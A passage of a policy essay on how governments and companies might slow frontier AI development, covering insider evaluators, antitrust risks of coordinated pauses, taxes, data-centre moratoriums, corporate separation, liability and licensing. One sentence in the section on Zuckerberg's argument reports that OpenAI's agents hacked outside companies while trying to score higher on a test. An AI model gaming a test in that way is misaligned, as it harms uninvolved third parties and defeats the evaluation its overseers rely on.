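Anthropic has committed on its own to Amodei's first step, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company and examine its training methods as well as its finished models, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluators get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. This step doesn't slow development, but it would let rivals check a later promise to slow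 down. The next step would limit speed through an agreement among companies in democratic countries. Amodei thinks parts of that agreement would need government support.

The White House accord kept the outside checks but not the limits. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it says a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor and put a board committee in charge of it all. Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which is voluntary. Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could discuss the pace of development at those meetings if the law allowed it.

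### Whether funding predicts willingness

The list of signatories is a poor guide to who wants to slow down, because Meta signed but opposes a joint slowdown. The replies to Amodei's essay are more useful. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk agreed after about an hour, Altman soon after noon, and Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist, that evening. Zuckerberg disagreed three days later.

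| Company | Main sources of money | Position on slowing down together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | AI customers and investors | For |
| OpenAI | AI customers and investors | For, and will admit evaluators too |
| xAI | Satellite internet, rent from other developers, investors | For |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing | For the general direction, with details to settle |
| Meta | Advertising | Against |
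| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | Unclear; not a signatory of the accord |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | Unclear; not a signatory of the accord |

Without Microsoft and Amazon, there are only five companies, too few to show whether funding matters. One of the five objects. If funding had no effect and each company was equally likely to be the one that objected, there would still be a 40% chance that the objector was one of the two diversified developers. If Google had objected too, both diversified developers would have objected and the other three companies would not have, but two objectors chosen at random would produce that result one time in ten.

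Google and Meta also disagree, so something besides advertising profits must explain the difference. Google has given up little so far by offering its support. Hassabis had already called for an AI standards body in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*), but Alphabet still expects to spend far more in 2027.

A company's place in the race might affect its willingness to slow down more than its funding does. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning when it asked everyone to slow down. That would explain Anthropic's stance but not OpenAI's, since a slowdown might have kept OpenAI behind.

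Zuckerberg says companies already have good reasons to be careful. He wrote that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, as quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). He also said that AI companies face "significant liability" for harm and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

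His argument works better for faults that customers notice than for harm to outsiders, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked while trying to score higher on a test. Liability covers outsiders too, and it can be expensive. Meta agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it misled consumers about its platforms' potential harm to children and teenagers, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). But that settlement came after young people had been using the products for years, and compensation that late would be little help after a catastrophe.

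Meta has at least promised to stop alone in some circumstances. In August Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic that each had said it would halt or pause if its models became too dangerous to control. *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI invoked its "critical" threshold that month for a model called Astra. OpenAI locked the model down and took extra precautions, but Altman still meant to release it soon. That plan didn't clearly break OpenAI's promise, which allowed work to resume once strong safeguards were in place. But it suggests that a company judging its own safeguards won't stop for long.

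The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is now great enough that a developer should stop even if nobody else does, and that others would then find it easier to follow. In Gan's model, rivals slow down slightly when one developer does, which gives his view a little support. Among the companies, the link between financial interest and opinion is clearest at Nvidia, which sells the chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said developers should pause if they find a product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

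### Waiting, paying and owning part of a rival

Outside profits could still affect the terms of an agreement. In a bargaining model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns proposing how to divide a gain, and every rejected offer costs them time. If a party keeps a fraction δ of the gain's value after each round of delay, whoever makes the first offer gets a share of

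(1 − δ of the other party) ÷ (1 − δ of one × δ of the other).

Here the gain might be room under a shared cap on computing power. If each round of delay reduces the gain's value by 2% for a diversified developer and 10% for a stand-alone developer, the diversified one gets about 85% of the gain when it makes the first offer and 83% when it doesn't, so its share depends far more on being able to wait than on going first.

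But a developer's patience depends on what happens to it during the talks. In the autumn of 2026, stand-alone developers had plenty of cash, and a company that is ahead in AI can comfortably keep negotiating whatever its other businesses earn. Diversified developers would have the advantage after a collapse in AI funding, when their rivals would need an agreement quickly.

A diversified developer can also afford to pay a rival to slow down. In the invented two-developer game above, a diversified developer with outside profits of 500 gains 32.5 if both slow instead of both racing, mostly because it no longer risks losing those profits in a catastrophe. A stand-alone developer with eager investors gains only 7.5. If its rival slows, the stand-alone developer gets 71 by racing and 50 by slowing, so it needs a payment of at least 21 to slow too. Any payment between 21 and 32.5 would leave both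 developers better off than if both raced.

If the diversified developer's managers ignored the danger, they would gain only 5 from a joint slowdown and couldn't offer a rival enough to agree to one. Such a payment would also risk an antitrust challenge. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that a drug company may break antitrust law by paying a competitor to delay a cheaper version of its medicine, and paying a rival to delay a better AI model looks similar.

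Alphabet and Amazon own shares in Anthropic and rent it computing power. The same game gives a rough idea of how that would affect negotiations, though this is an inference. A developer that owns 10% of its rival loses, through its shares, a tenth of whatever it takes from that rival. This makes it slightly more willing to match the rival's slowdown, which it would do if its outside profits were at least 358, compared with 420 if it owned nothing.

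Renting chips to a rival, however, gives the diversified developer a reason not to slow down, because a rival that trains less may need fewer chips. With outside profits of 500 and the same 10% stake, the developer still prefers a joint slowdown unless racing would bring it more than 35 in extra profit from rent. That is 70% of what it earns from AI when both slow, so rent is unlikely to change the preference of a company that takes the danger seriously. A company that ignores the danger would prefer to race if doing so brought it more than 5.5 in extra profit from rent.

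A cloud company with customers waiting would lose even less, because it could rent the chips to someone else. If demand was weak, contracts with minimum payments would protect it for a while, and Anthropic would keep paying for chips that it could use only to serve customers. Musk backed Amodei even though Anthropic could cancel its large contract with SpaceX at short notice, which is some evidence that companies that rent out chips don't always resist restraint.

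Companies that rent computing power to competitors might also help enforce an agreement. Google knows how much computing power it rents to Anthropic, and could threaten to refuse additional capacity if Anthropic broke an agreement. Anthropic can't see how much computing power Google gets from its own chips, and couldn't make a similar threat. An agreement between them would therefore depend more on the evaluators inside Google.

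### Why an agreement to pause might be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They automatically condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, whatever the companies' reasons. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause this way, since competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

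Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act rests on the judgement that competition produces better results, and a court can't excuse a restraint on the ground that competition is dangerous. AI developers who defended a pause on safety grounds would be making a very similar argument.

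Felstead sees some room for a different result because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the developers. This may not persuade a court, since people who drive over a badly built bridge didn't hire the engineer either. A better distinction is probably that the engineers' ban applied to every project, while a pause could be temporary and apply only to models that had failed a safety test.

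Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a pause of that kind. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it. Other developers receive a warning and stop work on similar models. Work resumes after the developers have dealt with the danger and met safety thresholds defined beforehand. Felstead ranks three versions of the scheme by legal risk:

- **Low risk:** each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. There is no agreement for a court to condemn.
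- **Medium risk:** each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The developers promise each other nothing, but one company's failed test still holds back the others' products.
- **High risk:** the developers sign an agreement with each other to pause.

The legally safest version of a coordinated slowdown is also the least likely to hold. A developer will slow down more readily if its rivals have made firm promises, must report failures, let others check on them and face penalties for cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these features to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

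Consumers sued over the slowdown before the companies had reached a formal agreement. On the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption, and the next day his policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google on 18 September. The plaintiffs rely on the executives' public statements and treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

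The case looks weak on those statements alone. Saying that the industry should slow down isn't an agreement to do so, and letting evaluators in doesn't reduce any company's output. The private talks could strengthen the case if they covered the speed of development. Meta refused to join in and isn't a defendant, so for now it faces the least antitrust risk.

Losing such a case could be costly, because courts triple the damages. If a pause cost 50 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, or $3.6 billion after tripling. Plaintiffs can collect all of it from any one member of a conspiracy, who has no right to make the others contribute. Alphabet would be an obvious target because it can pay, though $3.6 billion is only about a week of its operating cash flow. Its lawyers might worry more about years of litigation and further lawsuits from business customers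 and state attorneys general.

### Permission, a statute or a cartel

Amodei wants the US government to grant a narrow waiver so that competitors can hold certain safety conversations without breaking the law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond has suggested using section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies and give them some protection from antitrust claims. His proposal would fund an independent body to test models and include a procedure for coordinated delays. But US permission doesn't apply in Europe. Constantin notes that the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

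The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, surveyed antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the competition agencies. A developer can already ask the Justice Department how it would view a specific plan, though a favourable letter wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. One of the experts also warned that agencies shouldn't trade competition against safety and, citing the engineers' case, that they may not be able to.

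Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to pass a statute requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds. Companies that stopped would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring. A statute would also bind Meta, whereas a waiver helps only companies that want to cooperate. In June, Felstead saw no sign that such a statute was coming. Berkowitz reported that by September Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and members of Congress were asking to stay in session to act.

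Critics fear that the companies would use permission to cooperate as cover for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they want properly structured safety talks. A U.S. Chamber of Commerce expert cited a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that suppressed competition.

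The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei and Altman are sincere, because a joint pause could be profitable whether or not there is a danger to prevent. If every developer stopped training at once, each would save most of what it spends on training, and none would lose customers to a rival's new model. Amodei told a conference in September that companies were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value, so developers would still have plenty to sell during a pause. The common rule in Gan's model greatly lowers the chance of catastrophe, but it is defined as the pace that is best for the developers as a group, and a cartel would choose its pace the same way.

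The details of an agreement would show whether it was a safety measure or a cartel, because a cartel would resist most of the terms that developers worried about safety could accept. Those developers need to discuss test results and when to resume training, but not prices, customers or how to divide the market. They could also let outsiders decide when a pause ends and allow new companies to join on equal terms.

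### Whether Chinese funding changes what is possible

Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep the Americans' previous pace, a complete pause would erase the lead in six months. Halving American speed would erase it in a year, and a 25% reduction would erase it in two years. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend on American discoveries, because they would slow down too.

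The source of Chinese developers' funding probably matters more for reaching an agreement than for verifying compliance. A shortage of AI revenue wouldn't force a diversified developer such as Alibaba to negotiate, and state funding would protect a stand-alone developer such as Moonshot AI from the same pressure. But a government that funds a developer can order it to stop, and one commitment from Beijing could cover every Chinese company. A purely private agreement might be illegal in China too, because the country's Anti-Monopoly Law bars competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology, with exceptions for agreements that serve the public interest.

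Money from other businesses makes cheating easier to hide. A training run on 50,000 chips would take up half the capacity of a developer with 100,000 chips, but only 5% at a company with a million, most of them busy with advertisements, videos and cloud customers. This applies to Google and Meta as much as to Alibaba. Their published accounts wouldn't reveal the run because they don't separate frontier training from everything else, and a state laboratory might publish no accounts at all.

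Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June proposal, cited nuclear diplomacy as evidence that bitter rivals can still limit a dangerous technology, Quartz reported. But Anthropic admitted in the proposal that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. Evaluators inside each company could do better, but the US and Chinese governments would have to trust each other's evaluators or find some that both trusted.

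## Which government measures work on a developer that does not need AI revenue

A boycott or a tax on AI sales can slow a developer only if it needs the money. In the earlier example, a diversified developer has an operating cash flow of $160 billion, $20 billion of it from AI, while a stand-alone developer has revenue of $40 billion, all from AI. A boycott that cut each company's AI income by a fifth would cost the stand-alone developer 20% of its revenue but the diversified one only 2.5% of its cash flow.

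A government has more power over a diversified developer if it refuses to buy any of the company's products, not just its AI. Losing public contracts for office software and storage would hurt Microsoft far more than losing sales of an AI assistant, but the government would have to replace software that its departments use every day. Refusing to buy may have little effect even on a stand-alone developer when private demand is strong. Anthropic kept growing quickly in 2026 after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models.

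### Taxing AI sales

Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced a bill in August 2026 that would tax large AI companies on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever brings in more. The rates start at 2% and 3% and rise if unemployment goes above 5% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). In an interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, Casar said using two measures would stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token.

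Anthropic's revenue was running at about $67 billion a year in the third quarter, so a 3% tax on AI revenue would cost it $2 billion a year, more than 25% of its operating profit, unless it could raise its prices. Meta's apps earned about $1.1 billion in that quarter from everything except advertising. Even if all of that came from AI, the tax for the quarter would be $33 million, less than a thousandth of Meta's capital expenditure. Amodei has suggested a similar 3% tax and said it wasn't in his economic interest.

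The bill also counts some transactions between affiliated companies, so it might tax a laboratory that sells its models to its parent's search engine. But a company that uses its own models without setting a price for them would be harder to tax. A company running an open model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026).

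Casar wants the tax to pay for jobs, which conflicts with slowing AI down. The Tax Policy Center points out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that a tax that sharply reduces AI use doesn't raise much money.

### Why taxing profits hardly slows anyone

Diversified developers have large profits, so taxing those profits might seem a better way to slow them. But a profit tax doesn't change the return on a new project if the company can deduct the full cost immediately. Suppose a project costs $100 and returns $110 a year later. At the US federal rate of 21%, the deduction saves $21, so the company really invests $79. It keeps 79% of the $110, or $86.90, and its return is

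86.9 ÷ 79 = 110 ÷ 100 = 1.10.

The project earns 10% with or without the tax, because the government pays 21% of the cost and takes 21% of the proceeds. At a tax rate of 50%, the company would invest $50 and keep $55, still a 10% return. A higher rate would leave the company with less cash from its existing businesses, but that matters only if it can't easily borrow.

US law comes close to this for AI. In July 2025 Congress permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of most equipment, including servers, in the first year, and restored the same treatment for research done in the United States. Companies still spread the cost of foreign research over 15 years and the cost of data centre buildings over 39 years.

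An immediate deduction is worth most to a company that already has profits to deduct it from. If a diversified developer loses $10 billion on AI, it can subtract the loss from its advertising profits, save $2.1 billion in tax that year and bear only $7.9 billion. A company with no profits can carry the loss forward indefinitely, but can use it to offset no more than 80% of its taxable income in any later year. If it waits five years to use the loss and could earn 10% a year on its money elsewhere, the $2.1 billion saving is worth $1.3 billion today, so it bears $8.7 billion. If it never makes a profit, it bears the whole $10 billion.

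The gap is smaller for rented chips, because the cloud company that owns them takes the deduction and can pass some of it on through lower rent. A government could close the rest of the gap by allowing companies to deduct AI losses only from AI profits. Britain does something similar with North Sea oil, where companies can't use losses from other businesses to reduce the tax on their oil profits. A diversified developer would then bear the full $10 billion at first, though it might avoid this by assigning researchers and servers to its search business.

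The US also has a 15% minimum tax on the profits that its largest corporations report to shareholders. The tax still lets them deduct the cost of equipment quickly, and the Treasury has loosened it further. In the Senate Finance Committee's *Fact Sheet on Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax CRA Resolution*, opponents of the Treasury's change put its cost at $10.3 billion.

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would end the immediate deduction for equipment in AI data centres, except in buildings with a high environmental rating. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years but lose money from 2034, because companies would take the same deductions later. At 10% interest, spreading the deduction over the normal schedule for servers is equivalent to raising their price by about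 4%. This cost would fall mainly on companies with taxable profits, although stand-alone developers might pay higher rents. The main objection is that companies could build abroad instead. Thomson Reuters found that experts of different political views often wanted the tax code to treat AI like any other investment.

### Taxing computing power

A tax on computing power can apply to a developer that sells no AI. In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden's Democratic staff on the Senate Finance Committee published *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, a plan to tax data centre revenue at a few percent. A company that trains models in its own data centre has no revenue from renting it out, so the plan would calculate a minimum revenue figure from costs. It would add up part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's rent, wages and electricity, and a typical profit margin for the technology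 industry.

If a Meta data centre costs $10 billion a year on this measure and the margin is 20%, its minimum taxable revenue would be $12 billion. A 3% tax would come to $360 million even if the data centre earned nothing. The minimum might apply to operators with more than $25 billion of data centre assets, and to data centres used mainly by a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year on data centre services. It would cover the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic rent as well as what Google and Meta own.

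In *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent*, Michel (2026) objects that a revenue tax is hardest on operators with low profit margins. In his example, a data centre has revenue of $220 million and a 15% margin, so a 3% tax would take $6.6 million of its $33 million profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where he puts existing taxes at 80% of profit, the new tax would take the rest. This assumes that the operator can't raise its prices, which seems too pessimistic when customers are waiting for capacity. But if demand fell, the tax could drive out smaller operators and leave the hyperscalers with less competition.

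A 3% tax would barely slow either kind of developer. A developer with a fixed budget could buy about 3% less computing power, which in Gan's model delays the second milestone by five days. The price of computing would have to double to delay it by four months, and a developer with large outside profits could reduce the delay by spending more. Wyden's staff say the proposals wouldn't end data centre development, and they want the money mainly to help people harmed by AI's economic effects.

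Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for a tax based partly on the energy that data centres use, as Osmonbekov reports. The rate would have to be high to slow AI much. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre that used a gigawatt of power all year would pay $88 million, a small sum compared with the tens of billions of dollars it costs to build and equip one. Amazon, xAI, Oracle, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI pledged in March 2026 to cover the electricity costs their data centres cause (Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel's top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026)), but the effect of that pledge is also limited because companies this rich can afford to pay.

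### Power, permits and chips

A limit on construction constrains even a developer that doesn't need AI revenue, unless it can build elsewhere. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause large data centres, suspending state environmental permits for up to a year for those using at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The legislature had already passed a one-year pause on data centres above 20 megawatts, according to a briefing for the North Dakota Legislature. By December, many residents and environmental campaigners wanted the governor to sign a stricter law (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*). Maine's legislature also approved a pause, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a popular local project.

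New York's statewide moratorium on data centres is meant to protect the environment and the electricity grid, according to ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026), and other states and towns have mostly acted for similar reasons. Over 100 local governments have passed bans or restrictions, which have blocked or delayed an estimated $64 billion of projects (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*, 2026). That is about 9% of the roughly $700 billion that Wyden's staff expect hyperscalers to spend on data centres in 2026 alone, and companies can move many of those projects to other states.

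Texas matters more because so many companies want to build there. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott stopped approvals of new grid connections for data centres until officials had checked every project in the queue. Data centres accounted for about 90% of the 474 gigawatts that customers had requested (Foley & Lardner, 2026, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification*). That is more than half of peak US electricity demand, so many of the requests are probably speculative. The audit could help serious builders by removing those requests. The grid operator aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

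Texas law also requires customers using 75 megawatts or more to disclose information and to cut their electricity use in some circumstances, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. Such disclosures could help a government find large training sites. Federal regulators, however, want large customers connected sooner. In June they ordered six grid operators to justify or revise their rules for connecting these customers, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*.

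A national limit would be much harder to avoid. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes an AI law that includes government review of products before release. The bill has gained little support, and S&P Global (2026) thought its sweep and vagueness suggested "theatrics". If the bill stopped American developers' computing power from growing, the delay could be close to the 14 months in Gan's model, but developers could shorten it by renting data centres abroad. Opponents fear the bill would help China overtake the United States.

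Such a limit would favour companies that already own many chips. Google could move chips from advertising or its cloud business to frontier research, while OpenAI and Anthropic would probably pay more to rent theirs. Limiting the total number of chips on sale would have a similar effect, because the richest buyers could outbid everyone else. A limit on Nvidia's sales alone would not cover Google's own TPUs. To slow both kinds of developer, a government would have to cap the computing power each one uses for training, whether it owns or rents the chips.

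### Splitting AI from the other businesses

A government could also stop companies from funding frontier AI with profits from their other businesses. The mildest measure is to require separate accounts for frontier AI. That would make it easier to test for a subsidy or restrict tax deductions, but the parent company could keep funding it.

American regulators tried several kinds of separation on the telephone industry. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of industries other than telecommunications and to license its existing patents for free, so its telephone profits couldn't fund a general computer business. Corrigan reports that the release of more than 7,800 patents led to a 15% increase in follow-on innovation in other fields, and that people credit the settlement with helping to create the American semiconductor industry. This precedent weakens the case for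 using separation to slow a technology down, though the patent release probably contributed more to the innovation than the ban on entering other industries did.

In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission allowed AT&T to sell computer services, but only through a separate subsidiary. Six years later it decided that separate accounts would be enough, partly because separation had discouraged useful new services. A federal court found the commission's reasons inadequate in 1990. That same year NYNEX, a regional telephone company, settled charges that one of its subsidiaries had overcharged its telephone businesses for supplies, which let it pass the cost on to telephone customers. Separate subsidiaries didn't prevent this because they had the same parent. The 1984 break-up of AT&T did more to separate the businesses by putting local telephone service under companies AT&T didn't own, but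 it came nearly ten years after the government sued.

Corrigan suggests separating hyperscalers' cloud businesses from the rest of each company, because cloud profits can subsidise AI and the companies' own researchers get computing power at cost. If Google's AI research stayed with search, it would lose the cloud profits and have to pay market rates for chips, but it could still draw on advertising. In the earlier Microsoft example, a chip that cost its owner $10,000 a year would rent for $15,000, so a fixed budget would pay for a third fewer chips. In Gan's model, that reduction causes a delay of just over two months, although competitors could rent the chips instead.

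The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, would separate AI from all other businesses within 90 days. An AI company could not share directors with a non-AI company, lend to one or belong to one, so SpaceX would have to separate from xAI. But the bill counts data centres and computing hardware as AI businesses, so Google could keep much of its cloud business together with its models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) raises the question of how an integrated company could distinguish its AI business from the rest. Search, for example, would be hard to classify because AI now writes many of the answers.

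The parent could also give the new company years of cash before the split. After that, the new company would be a stand-alone developer, which isn't necessarily easier to slow. In the invented two-developer game, the diversified developer would stop matching a rival's slowdown if it lost its outside profits while investors were still eager to fund it. Separation would therefore slow AI most when investors were wary, and might make the race worse when they weren't.

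The Sanders bill would give the government 50% of each AI company's shares, with voting rights. Whenever a company issued more shares, it would have to issue the same number to the government for free, so raising money would dilute existing owners about twice as much. This would discourage stand-alone developers that rely on selling shares. To prevent relocation, the bill would tax companies that move abroad on paper but keep their management and significant business in the United States.

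The government's directors would have to promote public safety, even at the expense of profit. But the bill forbids the government from using its votes in a way that coordinates competing companies, so the government could press one company to slow down but probably couldn't use its votes to make them all slow down together.

### Making the parent liable

A diversified developer can usually protect its advertising profits from damages by putting its AI work in a subsidiary. However, the US Supreme Court confirmed in a 1998 pollution case that a parent company can be liable if it ran the polluting plant itself. Congress could go further and make parent companies liable for harm caused by any frontier model their subsidiaries train. This would make a diversified developer more careful but wouldn't help with a stand-alone developer too poor to pay for the harm it caused.

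A government could instead require every developer to prove in advance that it could pay. American hazardous waste facilities must do this for the cost of closing down, using insurance, money set aside or a guarantee from a parent company. If each AI developer had to guarantee $100 billion, Alphabet could simply sign a guarantee and Anthropic could use about half its cash, but a smaller company might have to close. The rule would reduce the number of poorly funded developers and entrench the richest ones.

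Fines can also count outside revenue. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a model provider's worldwide annual revenue. A provider with revenue of $400 billion, $20 billion of it from AI, could be fined up to $12 billion, or 60% of its AI revenue. A provider whose only revenue was $20 billion from AI could be fined at most $600 million. But fines, like damages, come after the harm. A company might also sell its riskiest work to an independent firm with few assets.

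### Licensing release and training

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes regulating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be independently tested for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks.

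Blocking a model's release still works partly by reducing the developer's revenue. Suppose a delay costs each developer $10 billion in sales. That is a quarter of the stand-alone developer's annual revenue in the earlier example, but only 6% of the diversified developer's cash flow. Either could keep training a stronger model during the delay, though the diversified one could more easily afford to. A rule that covers only sales to the public might also miss a model that a company uses only for its own research.

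Requiring a licence for large training runs would restrict development directly, and a developer couldn't use outside profits to buy its way around a refusal. Inspectors would still have to find secret runs, which are easier to hide among a diversified developer's many chips, and companies might train abroad. Amodei thinks AI may eventually need stricter rules than aircraft do, but he wants safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, because a government could misuse licensing to punish a developer it disliked.

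The effects in the table below are judgements, for developers as well funded as the leading ones were in late 2026.

| Measure | Diversified developer | Stand-alone developer | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boycott of AI products | Hardly affected | Hurt if other demand is weak | Customers lose useful AI |
| Government refuses to buy anything from the company | Hurt if it sells a lot to government | Same as an AI boycott | Departments depend on the products |
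| 3% tax on AI sales | Pays little if it sells little AI | Loses profit but barely slows | Misses models used in-house |
| Higher profit tax with immediate deduction | Same return on new projects | Same return if it has taxable profits | Raises money without slowing AI |
| AI losses deductible only from AI profits | Loses a tax advantage | Little change | Companies can relabel costs |
| No immediate deduction for AI equipment | Servers cost about 4% more in effect | May pay higher rent | Investment moves abroad |
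| 3% tax on computing power | Delayed by days | Delayed by days, with less profit | Hardest on low-margin operators |
| State pause on data centres | Builds elsewhere | Rents elsewhere | Relocation |
| National limit on data centres or total chip sales | Slows, but can reassign chips it owns | Slows, and pays higher rent | Favours existing owners and foreign rivals |
| Cap on each developer's training | Slows | Slows | Hard to verify |
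| Separate companies | Loses outside money and a reason for caution | Little change unless it has other businesses | AI is hard to separate from search and cloud |
| Parent liability | More careful | Little change | Comes after the harm |
| Guarantee of ability to pay | Can provide it easily | May have to close if small | Entrenches the richest |
| Block on release | Loses sales but can keep training | Loses revenue it needs for training | Misses models used in-house |
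| Licence to train | Must stop if refused | Must stop if refused | Secret runs, relocation and political misuse |
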